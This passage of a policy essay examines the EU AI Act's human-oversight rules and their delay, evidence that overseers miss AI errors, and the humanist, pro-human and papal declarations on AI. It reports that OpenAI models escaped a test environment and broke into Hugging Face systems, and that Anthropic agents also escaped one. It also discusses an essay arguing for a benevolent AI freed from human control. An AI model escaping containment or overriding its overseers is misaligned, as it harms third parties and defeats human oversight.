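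The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, also has duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Chapter XII*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets fines for providers and deployers of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

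| Text | Who must act | Where human oversight applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | "Humans" | All AI | None |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Organisations that choose to comply | All AI, in three degrees | None |
| OECD principles, 2019 and 2024 | Anyone active in building or running AI | All AI, as the context requires | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Governments | All AI, especially life-and-death decisions | None |
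| EU AI Act, 2024 | Provider and deployer | High-risk uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

This largely meets the test of who must do what, and what would count as a breach. A hospital that put nobody in charge of a high-risk system would clearly be in breach, and so would a company whose system could not be stopped safely. Other cases are less clear. Suppose a bank employee has to approve 300 automated credit decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. She is trained and has the authority to overrule the software. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision, so the bank could argue that this is effective oversight, and a regulator could reply that she lacks the necessary support because she has no time to think.

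Article 14 is equally loose about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It requires the system to be supplied in a form that enables users to "remain aware" of this tendency. An on-screen warning might satisfy that wording even if it made no one more careful.

The most exact requirement applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But governments may exempt the police, border guards, and migration and asylum authorities if the law considers the check disproportionate, even though mistakes by these bodies could deprive someone of their liberty.

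The principle now carries penalties, but it applies much less widely. Article 14 doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not apply to the life-and-death decisions that most worried UNESCO. The question of whether to delegate returned in the form of outright bans on some uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Metzinger's red lines, which the experts had dropped from voluntary guidelines, became the part of the law with the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

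### How vague wording delayed the law

Technical standards were meant to spell out what phrases in the Act such as "effectively overseen" require. A standard might specify, for example, how to test whether users notice a system's errors. European standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards before the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but they fell behind.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a law that would amend several others at once. The Commission originally wanted the new date to depend partly on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Parliament approved the final version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the member states followed on 29 June. It took effect on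 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the late creation of national supervisory bodies. In this case, vagueness delayed the law, because legislators had left the hard details to others and then postponed the duties because companies didn't know what they had to do.

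Postponing the rules was reasonable if companies had no way to know what compliance required. The European Commission argued that the new timetable would help ensure that the standards existed before the rules applied. But a fixed date doesn't guarantee that the standards will be ready, and if they are late again, companies can make the same case for another delay.

The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), also exempts some older systems. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years. Most software changes often, so many companies will probably lose the exemption eventually, but it gives them a reason to avoid significant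 design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The amendment weakened another duty that bears on oversight. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they need only take measures to help staff learn, and no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission had proposed to relieve companies of this duty altogether.

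Critics attacked the changes from both sides. Civil liberties groups called the omnibus a rollback of fundamental rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time. The civil liberties groups have the stronger argument about the delay, since people refused a job or a loan go without the new protection for another sixteen months. Raposo is right that the delay leaves the difficult wording of the high-risk rules largely unchanged.

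### What applies in December 2026

Much of the Act already applies. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Since August 2026, companies have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

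Two further changes took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act now bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse. The Commission counts this as a ninth prohibited practice, while the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts it as a ninth and a tenth. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, sound or video must now also mark the output so that software can detect it.

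The ban on sexual deepfakes moved quickly, becoming binding about a year after the Commission's proposal of November 2025, which had not included it. Legislators could describe the harm precisely, and hardly anyone was willing to defend it in public. But a general-purpose image generator breaks the ban only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so courts may have to interpret those words, as Australian courts may have to interpret the rules for social media.

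| Which of the four dates | When | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| In use | By 2016 | Programs that scored borrowers and defendants; AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go |
| Principle stated | 2017 to 2021 | From early translation networks to GPT-3, which wrote fluent but unreliable text |
| Binding rule | February 2025 for bans; August 2025 for general-purpose models; December 2027 for most human oversight | In 2025, chatbots that worked through problems step by step |
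| First enforced | Formal requests for information in August 2026; no known fine by early December | Agents able to break out of a test environment |

The first binding parts of the Act took effect eight years after the Asilomar meeting. The rules on human oversight of high-risk systems will take effect almost eleven years after it, if the date holds. That is quick compared with the campaign against the British slave trade, but the technology changed much more in the meantime. Article 14, which contains the oversight rules, was written mainly for systems that recommend something to a person, who then decides. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on its own before anyone checks. The 2026 amendment does mention agents, listing them under "other emerging AI technologies" in an annex on the bodies that certify AI systems.

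The starting date also depends on what one counts as the principle. France limited automated judgments in court in 1978, and EU data protection law already gives people some protection before Article 14 applies. Since 2018 it has generally barred companies from making decisions with serious effects by software alone, and where it allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human to intervene. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a German credit agency, which had argued that it only produced a score and the bank made the decision. The court held that the score counts as the decision if the bank relies on it heavily. This ruling addresses the case of the bank employee and her 96 seconds better than Article 14 does, because the court considered what determined the outcome rather than who pressed the button.

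### Whether overseers catch mistakes

A clear rule on oversight would still achieve little if people are bad at overseeing machines. In 2022, the American scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

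The Commission's own research centre provided evidence for this view in 2025. Its researchers had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system built to be fair and others from one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. They had the authority to reject the advice, as Article 14 requires, but that didn't help them recognise when they should. An experiment can't reproduce the pressures of a real workplace, but a clerk with a queue of cases would probably check the advice less carefully.

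Better systems may make this problem worse, since people who have seen a system get hundreds of cases right have little reason to examine the next one closely, and so are more likely to miss its rare mistakes. To measure how "effective" oversight is, a standard could require providers to plant known errors and count how many the overseers find, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons.

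Many organisations aren't ready for even the simpler duties. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in October 2024 that Dutch central government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 AI systems they reported to it. A practitioner writing for IAPP before the original August 2026 deadline had the impression, not based on a survey, that companies could usually name three or four of their AI systems at first, then remembered others, and often had gaps in their records of who was overseeing each system.

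National governments have been slow too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for supervising AI, according to Gao Ya (2026) of the Chinese business news service Yicai. Companies had little reason to fear enforcement where the government had not yet set up a regulator.

### The most capable models

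The Asilomar principles went beyond human oversight of loans and job applications to address AI that might threaten humanity as a whole. This concern almost vanished from the texts of 2019 and 2021. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 also had no special rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and about thirteen months later, in December 2023, negotiators agreed to revise the bill to include such rules, although France, Germany and Italy had pressed for self-regulation instead.

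The resulting rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that a company can check for itself. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The preamble mentions weapons, loss of human control and models that copy themselves, so some of the Asilomar concerns did enter the law. But the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

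The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. The Commission said it prefers to check compliance through technical discussions with companies. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

By then it had a serious case to consider. During security tests in July, OpenAI's models had escaped an environment designed to keep them off the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that agents from Anthropic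 also escaped a test environment that summer. In early December, the AI Office was preparing formal cases against both companies and could open them that month or in January.

Even without the delay, Article 14 would not have applied to these tests, because they were not among the Act's listed high-risk uses. The office would have to rely on the broader duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. OpenAI could argue that this duty requires testing a model for dangerous abilities. Regulators could answer that a test that ends in a break-in at another company has failed to contain the risk.

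## Two declarations on AI: the humanist movement and the pro-human coalition

While the EU spent years turning principles into duties, groups outside government kept writing new principles. In July 2025 the international humanist movement, whose members are mostly non-religious, adopted a declaration on AI. In March 2026 an American coalition of trade unions, evangelical leaders, AI researchers and others published another. Both declarations call for humans to stay in control of AI, but they differ on what a hospital should do if its AI sorted patients better than its doctors did.

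### How humanists revised their creed

In 1933, 34 Americans, including the philosopher John Dewey and a number of Unitarian ministers, signed the first Humanist Manifesto. They thought that science and economic change had undermined the old religious beliefs, and proposed a religion without the supernatural. They said almost nothing about the dangers of technology, and ended by declaring that man had within himself the power to achieve the world of his dreams.

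The philosopher Paul Kurtz and the Unitarian minister Edwin Wilson drafted a second humanist manifesto in 1973, and admitted at the start that events had made the first look far too optimistic. Its article on technology, one of 17, objects to controlling or modifying people without their consent, and adds that what is technically feasible isn't always desirable. But it also opposes censoring basic research on moral grounds. A year later Paul Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to postpone some basic research, though a voluntary pause isn't censorship.

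Kurtz's *Humanist Manifesto 2000*, published in 1999, added what he called planetary ethics. He argued that people have duties to humanity as a whole, including those not yet born, and that each generation should try to leave the planet better than it found it. Jonas had derived a similar duty from metaphysics and left open who would carry it out. Kurtz proposed an agency to monitor the environment, as well as an elected world parliament and an international tax, both of which are still only proposals.

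The international movement has its own creed, the Amsterdam Declaration, written in 1952 and rewritten in 2002 and 2022. The 1952 version already held that science supplies means but not ends. The current one includes a duty of care to future generations and to all sentient beings. The World Humanist Congress reaffirmed it in Humanists International's *The Ottawa Declaration on Humanism as Resistance* (2026). The Ottawa declaration warns that human progress "is not automatic or inevitable", a much less confident view than the signatories of 1933 held.

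Forty years passed between the first two manifestos. The movement responded to AI much faster, adopting its declaration less than three years after ChatGPT came out. But changing a society's morals is far harder than getting a few hundred delegates to revise a text.

### The Luxembourg Declaration

The general assembly of Humanists International, the movement's global body, passed the declaration in Luxembourg on 6 July 2025. Humanists UK drafted it with advice from AI experts, according to its article *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025), which describes such declarations as binding statements of organisational policy. They bind humanist organisations, but not companies or governments.

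Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) opens with the claim that AI is developing "far more rapidly than current ethical frameworks and governance structures can adapt". The claim about governance is easy to support, since the EU has just postponed its rules on human oversight. The claim about ethics is weaker. Researchers at Asilomar had agreed in 2017 that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, and the humanists' remedy is reason, compassion, dignity and freedom, which they had been recommending for decades. If those values are still the right ones, the problem is more that people have not applied them than that ethics has fallen behind.

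Ten principles follow. Under the first, AI must never displace human judgment or responsibility, and decisions that deeply affect people's lives "must always remain in human hands". The second is that AI should not enrich a privileged few, and the sixth is that workers who suffer from it need training and social protection. The fourth calls for laws that let everyone decide how others use their personal data and contest how organisations use technology. Under the fifth, governments and business leaders should commit to long-term safety research and to aligning AI with human goals. The seventh would guarantee artists payment and credit. The eighth calls for laws against deliberate deception that also protect free expression, but includes no guidance on what to do when these aims conflict. The tenth, the most hopeful, is to use AI ambitiously to give people more freedom and leisure.

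The third principle, democratic governance, is that no "corporation, nation, or special interest should wield unaccountable power" through technology. A parliament could claim to meet this whether it licensed every powerful model or left AI to the market, since voters can remove it either way. Under this principle, lawmakers and regulators should also acquire enough expertise to keep pace with AI, though it sets no standard for how much is enough. This requirement is the declaration's most direct answer to the problem of speed, and it is sensible because a regulator can hire engineers sooner than a population can change its values.

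Under the ninth principle, leaders should prioritize reducing environmental harm and "long-term risks to human survival", for the sake of future people, other animals and ecosystems. Jonas would have found this too weak. He forbade gambling with humanity's existence, but under this principle a government could fund a small research institute and claim to have made survival a priority.

The ninth principle can also conflict with the third. Future people can't vote, as Jonas complained, and present voters may prefer cheaper AI to safer AI. The humanists did not rank their principles. They could reply that elected bodies should decide, guided by the ninth principle, but future generations would then depend entirely on the goodwill of present voters.

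### In the House of Lords and in Brussels

On 5 June 2026 the Archbishop of Canterbury, Sarah Mullally, opened a House of Lords debate on AI, soon after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on the subject. She called for "pro-human" AI, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lord Cashman, a patron of Humanists UK, urged ministers "not to reinvent the wheel" but to use the Luxembourg Declaration. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said that humanists, churches, AI experts and the public all agreed, and asked what the government was waiting for.

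The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the government preferred to regulate AI according to its context and to strengthen existing regulators, as Humanists UK's *UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles* (2026) reports. Humanists UK then sent her a copy of the declaration.

The agreement that Clement-Jones described did not extend to whether Britain should pass a law. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the opposition's closing speech, Markham (2026) also called for people to defend human dignity, but he warned against "regulating ourselves into irrelevance" while China and others pressed ahead.

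Four days after the debate, Liam Whitton, one of the declaration's main authors, spoke at the European Parliament, which has a duty to consult religious and philosophical organisations. According to Humanists UK's *Humanists helping to shape global AI regulations* (2026), he asked members to recognise that the law doesn't properly cover companion apps for lonely people, to worry about the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, and not to weaken companies' duty to teach their staff about AI. Whitton's speech, *Regulating AI for public health and well-being* (2026), quoted the principle about human hands and warned that hospitals might come to depend on unregulated AI for diagnosis and triage before the rules applied. He asked who could be sure that the EU would not extend the deadlines again.

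The declaration gave humanists an agreed position to argue from, and they used it within a year. Parliament still approved the delay and the weaker duty to train staff.

### Humanists who disagree

Some humanists think the movement fears the wrong thing. In *The Case for a Human-Centered, Runaway AI* (The Humanist, 2026), Ahmed Bouzid argues that people are probably right to fear the AI that companies are now building, but wrong to blame its intelligence. An AI that manipulated customers and replaced workers whenever this was cheaper would have learned its makers' real values, not rebelled against them. Bouzid then imagines a powerful AI committed to human flourishing that gets out of control. It might decide that rationing insulin is intolerable for patients, and expose the patents, rebates and lobbying that keep the drug expensive.

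Bouzid is right that an AI under perfect human control can still do great harm if the wrong people control it. But his alternative requires engineers to know how to make a machine reliably committed to flourishing. It also requires people to agree on what flourishing is, and people could not agree on what a morality pill should do. If the machine had learned a slightly mistaken idea of flourishing, nobody could correct it, so his proposal has the same flaw as the well-intentioned tyranny that Jonas considered.

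*Can Humanism Survive the Coming Transhumanist Revolution?*, an older essay in the same magazine, *The Humanist*, rejects any halt to progress. It argues that many people would starve without modern farming, and that an asteroid will eventually hit the Earth unless technology improves. It therefore recommends that humanists guide the transhumanist revolution instead of resisting it.

By contrast, David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, asked his employer to excuse him from using AI at work because of his humanist beliefs, and the university agreed (Beyer, 2026, *Humanist Secures Workplace Accommodations from Personal AI Use*). The American Humanist Association supported him. The Luxembourg Declaration doesn't require humanists to avoid AI, since its first principle begins by welcoming what AI can help people do. Someone who rejects AI and someone who wants to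 set a benevolent one free can both call themselves humanists, so the label alone doesn't establish much about a person's view of AI.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The American text came from the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2017 Asilomar meeting. A coalition met in New Orleans in January 2026 to approve it, and the institute published it on 4 March. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) also names Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

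The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out 33 principles in five groups: human control, the concentration of power, children and relationships, individual liberty, and the liability of companies. The first principle, that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", repeats the wording of the 2017 Asilomar principles. Much of the rest does not appear there. Companies would have to test chatbots for mental health risks before release, as drug makers test drugs, and executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties.

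Both declarations defend human dignity, but the American one is openly hostile to transhumanism. Its preamble condemns a "fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The declaration also protects faith communities, which a secular text would be unlikely to single out.

The two movements could disagree about machines that feel. Under the pro-human text, nobody may grant an AI system legal personhood or design one that would deserve it. The Amsterdam Declaration grounds morality in the capacity to suffer and flourish, so humanists would owe some care to an AI that could suffer, while the coalition would still deny it legal personhood. The coalition reasonably holds that nobody should build such an AI, but that doesn't settle how to treat one built by accident.

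Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the text, so they did not have to accept every principle. Bannon and Rice can therefore both sign without agreeing on, for example, how far "democratic support" should limit what a president may decide about AI. The group behind Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration* (2026) is also running a public campaign to collect a million names, which asks people to endorse only the five group headings.

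### A hospital whose AI is better than its doctors

Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 patients, and 100 of them need immediate treatment. Triage means identifying those 100. The hospital's doctors, working alone, miss 10 of them, while an AI system misses 4.

The hospital could let doctors decide with the AI's advice. Suppose they catch one of the AI's four mistakes, but wrongly overrule it in three cases where it recognised an emergency. They would then miss 4 − 1 + 3 = 6 patients, which is fewer than doctors alone but more than the AI alone. Human review improves on the AI only if people correct more mistakes than they introduce, and the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending suggests that they often can't tell which advice to reject.

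Alternatively, the AI could set the order, and doctors could move any patient up the queue but never down. They could still correct the one mistake they noticed but could not make the other three, so the hospital would miss only 3 emergencies.

| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | Does the decision remain in human hands? | Did humans choose whether to delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide alone | 10 | Yes | Yes |
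| Doctors decide with AI advice | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors approve whatever the AI recommends | 4 | In name only | Yes, if the hospital chose this |
| AI decides, doctors can only raise a patient's priority | 3 | Mostly not | Yes |

A patient's place in the queue can decide whether she lives, so the decision deeply affects her life. Under the Luxembourg principle a doctor must make it, and the word "always" rules out an exception for a machine that performs better. The hospital would therefore have to choose one of the first two arrangements. If it saw 50,000 patients a year, the second arrangement would miss 150 more emergencies than the fourth.

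The pro-human principle allows all four, provided that people chose the arrangement, but it doesn't specify which people. The hospital's managers could choose without asking any doctors or patients, and a company that sold the system could say that humanity remained in control.

Humanists could object that the figures are too simple. An AI that does better on average may do worse with children or with patients who speak little English, and its accuracy may fall when the hospital updates the software. Doctors who stop doing triage may lose the skill and be unable to take over when the system fails. These are good reasons to test the system on different groups of patients, keep doctors in practice and let them intervene, but they don't show that a doctor must make every decision even when more patients die as a result.

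A patient who waited too long should also be able to reach a person who must answer for the delay, as should the customer in Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's insurance example. But a hospital can make a doctor responsible for the triage system without having her make each decision, just as a chief surgeon is responsible for operations she doesn't perform.

Mullally, a former nurse, made a more useful distinction in the Lords. She did not think a machine should ever replace the person who sits with a patient to deliver terrible news or supports a woman giving birth, but she welcomed AI that monitors a baby's heartbeat or helps predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Much of what patients need when they hear bad news or give birth is another person's presence, whereas monitoring and prediction mostly need to be accurate. Triage is largely the latter kind of work, although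 a frightened patient still needs someone to talk to.

Some principles in the Luxembourg Declaration would support this view. The fifth makes protecting people from harm a foundation of all AI systems, and the tenth expresses hope for advances in medicine. A hospital could cite either in favour of the fourth arrangement, and a critic could cite the first principle against it. The first principle is clear about who must decide, but the declaration is vague about what to do when following that principle kills people.

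A better, more detailed rule for the hospital might let the AI set the order of patients once an independent trial had shown that it missed fewer emergencies than the staff in every large group of patients. The rule would also name the doctor in charge, allow anyone on duty to raise a patient's priority, and give each patient the right to ask for a human review. An inspector could check in an afternoon whether the hospital had met all these requirements.

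### Labels, and whether precision costs support

Some of the Future of Life Institute's 33 principles are much closer to rules. One would require a clear label on anything made by AI that people might reasonably mistake for human work. An unlabeled, realistic AI video of a politician would breach it. Some cases are hard, such as an article that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, and the principle doesn't specify whether the user, the AI company or the platform must add the label. But most people could apply it to most examples. The EU has required labels on deepfakes since August 2026, under an act that it passed well before the declaration.

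Such precise demands might reduce support, because they give people something specific to oppose. The Future of Life Institute's own poll, *AI Principles* (2026), provides a rough test. In February 2026, the institute asked 1,004 likely American voters how far they agreed with statements close to those in the declaration.

| Principle | What would clearly breach it | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | Hard to say | 83% |
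| Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly | A system that its operators can't switch off | 83% |
| AI content that could pass for human work needs a label | A realistic AI video without one | 77% |
| Executives should face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or banned child-targeted AI | A law without such penalties | 77% |
| AI should solve real problems and create authentic value | Hard to say | 71% |
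| Society should share AI's benefits broadly | Hard to say | 67% |

Being specific doesn't seem to have made a principle less popular. The demand for an off-switch had as much support as the general demand for control, and two of the vaguest principles had the least. The margin of error was 4.7 points, so small differences mean little. The institute called human control the most popular principle in its press release, but 85% of respondents agreed that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI.

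The poll is much weaker evidence of what people would accept in practice. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Nobody asked whether they would keep a doctor in charge of triage if that meant more deaths, and the 83% probably include people who would choose each of the four arrangements. The institute also had respondents choose between opposing statements, one of which was that mandatory oversight slows progress and blocks useful systems. They still preferred human control by 77% to 11%. This is stronger evidence than simple agreement, but it is easy to give up progress in general when answering a survey.

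Some respondents may also have answered carelessly. About 10% disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Few people can believe companies should be allowed to do this, so some respondents probably misread the question or got tired of a long list.

Precise proposals are more likely to lose support among those who would have to obey them. A company can endorse human control without changing anything, but a rule on labels or criminal liability costs it money and gives it a reason to lobby. Precision may also discourage organisations from signing, which would explain why the coalition asked only for agreement in spirit. Voters who answer a poll don't have these reasons to hesitate.

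### Two conditions for superintelligence

The coalition took its most important demand from an earlier text. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Paolo Benanti, who advised the Vatican on AI, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The institute's newsletter adds that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000 signatures.

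Like the warning about mirror life, the statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. It calls for public consent as well as safety, as the 2015 summit on gene editing did, but neither specified which scientists must agree, whose public must approve, or who would judge that they had. This omission is a bigger weakness here, because a superintelligence built in the most enthusiastic country could affect the whole world.

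The signatories already interpret it differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had requested in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The signatories of Bertrand Russell's manifesto also disagreed about what their text meant in 1955.

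When the coalition repeated the demand in March 2026, it changed one word. The original requires a consensus that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, while the later text requires a consensus that they *can*. The difference could be important because scientists might agree that a careful team with unlimited time could do it safely, but still expect rival companies in a hurry to do it badly. That would satisfy the later condition but not the earlier one.

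A ban must also define what it forbids. The institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This describes a finished system, so the ban would miss the work leading up to it, as would a ban that covers only finished mirror bacteria. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations shows that lawmakers can choose a measurable point earlier in development, though such a number soon goes out of date.

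Public support is the easier of the two conditions to measure. In the February poll, 69% agreed with the ban, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. An earlier poll, which the institute released with the statement, found 64% in favour of waiting until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have got that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation, which would count anyone undecided as an opponent. The polls show that public buy-in is absent now, but not what people would think after a year of cheap medicines from ever more capable AI.

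The declaration may also already be out of date. It forbids designing AI that can "autonomously self-improve", but a company that uses AI for much of the work of improving its AI could argue that this isn't autonomous as long as an employee approves each change. By September 2026 the institute was calling for immediate pressure on AI companies to limit the use of AI to improve AI.

### Laws and elections in 2026

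On 5 November 2026, two days after the American midterm elections, the institute declared that "The pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman, 2026). Kleinman's *Statement* said that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who promised to regulate AI, but it named no candidate or law. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, drew a similar lesson in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) and argued that her party should not wait until 2028 to act.

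Neither claim shows that the declaration changed a result. The institute had planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states, and other groups were pressing candidates too. In October, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that one of them, Guardrails Action, had threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety rules. Voters also had their own reasons, such as electricity bills and jobs. The news site Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although groups campaigning for AI safety had done well.

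Official action is also hard to trace to the declaration. Five days after it came out, the institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The directive fits the principles on children, but officials must have begun planning it before the declaration came out, and it isn't a law. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. The institute welcomed the call but wanted practical measures.

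The Luxembourg Declaration has been easier to trace, because its supporters quoted it by name to a British minister and to the European Parliament. However, the British government promised no new law, and the European Parliament postponed an existing one. The coalition may have a better opportunity when the new Congress meets in January 2027 under Democratic control. Its text would also be easier to recognise in a bill, because a clause on criminal penalties for AI executives has fewer possible sources than a promise to keep humans in charge.

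## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

The Luxembourg Declaration binds only humanist organisations, whereas Pope Leo XIV leads a church of about 1.4 billion people. In May 2026 he published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Latin for "magnificent humanity"), which addresses AI. An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, and often addresses people outside it too. It has no legal force, and Catholics have not always followed papal teaching, so Leo can only persuade. He thinks that norms develop more slowly than technology, and he proposes slowing the technology so that communities have time to decide what they want from it.

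### The model of 1891

Leo XIV signed the letter on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on industrial workers, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican released the new letter on 25 May.

*Rerum Novarum* shows how a pope can draw a new rule from an old principle. Leo XIII wrote in 1891 that justice requires a wage large enough to support a thrifty worker, even if the worker has agreed to less. Many employers held that a wage was fair if the worker had freely agreed to it, but Leo argued that a man who accepts too little because he fears something worse is a victim of force. The duty to treat workers justly was ancient, but Leo applied it differently because factory work had changed the facts.

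He didn't specify how much was enough, but in 1906 the American priest John Ryan estimated that a family in an American city needed at least $600 a year. In 1913 Edwin O'Hara, a priest who had studied under Ryan, helped win a compulsory minimum wage for women and minors in Oregon. The principle had taken 22 years to become a binding rule in one American state.

Leo XIII was also late, writing 120 years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill in Derbyshire and seven years after Germany passed its law on industrial accidents. Leo XIV published his encyclical only three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, and the Vatican had already backed a short list of AI principles, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, in 2020. The Church has been slower to judge its own conduct. The magazine UnHerd notes that the 40,000-word encyclical digresses at length about the Church's complicity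 in slavery. Pope Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839, 32 years after Britain banned it.

### Old principles in a new framework

Leo argues in paragraphs 93 and 94 that new technologies such as AI "require a new spiritual, ethical and political framework". His predecessor Francis made a similar claim in 2015, writing that technological development "has not been accompanied by a development in human responsibility, values and conscience". Yet the principles Leo applies to AI come from existing Catholic teaching.

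| Principle | Meaning | What it could require of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Everyone has equal worth, whatever they can do | Hospitals don't ration care by a program's estimate of a patient's usefulness |
| Common good | Society should provide the conditions in which everyone can flourish | The public can still find reliable news |
| Subsidiarity | The smallest group able to make a decision well should make it | A school decides how its teachers use AI, and its software supplier doesn't |
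| Solidarity | People are responsible for one another | Those who gain from automation help those who lose their jobs |
| Universal destination of goods | The goods of the earth are for everyone | Poor countries share in the wealth that AI produces |

Leo therefore revises less than Jonas did. Jonas thought the old principles could not supply a duty to later generations, so he wrote a new principle. Leo keeps the old principles and asks for new ways of applying them, including new institutions. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) complains that he called for a framework but fell short of providing one. The complaint is fair about institutions. But if his five principles are sound, the delay he describes is mostly a political failure, because the principles existed before the technology did.

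### Who would slow AI down

Leo warns in paragraph 98 that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, which also applies to the encyclical. He adds that even developers have a limited understanding of their systems, because they create a structure within which the system's abilities grow rather than designing every detail. In paragraph 106 he observes that norms and institutions develop more slowly than technology. In paragraph 107 he calls for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

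Ord also recommended slowing down, but mainly so that humanity could survive long enough to grow wiser. Leo's reason has more to do with consent. If a technology changes how people work and learn before they can discuss it, they have lost something even if the change turns out well.

This would require a large slowdown. Suppose a parliament needs three years to debate and pass a law, while AI companies release a new generation of models every six months. By the time the law passes, the models will be six generations ahead of those that prompted it. To reduce the gap to two generations, companies would have to develop and release models at a third of their former pace, one generation every 18 months. If they delayed only the releases and kept training stronger models in private, the public would be debating systems that the companies had already surpassed.

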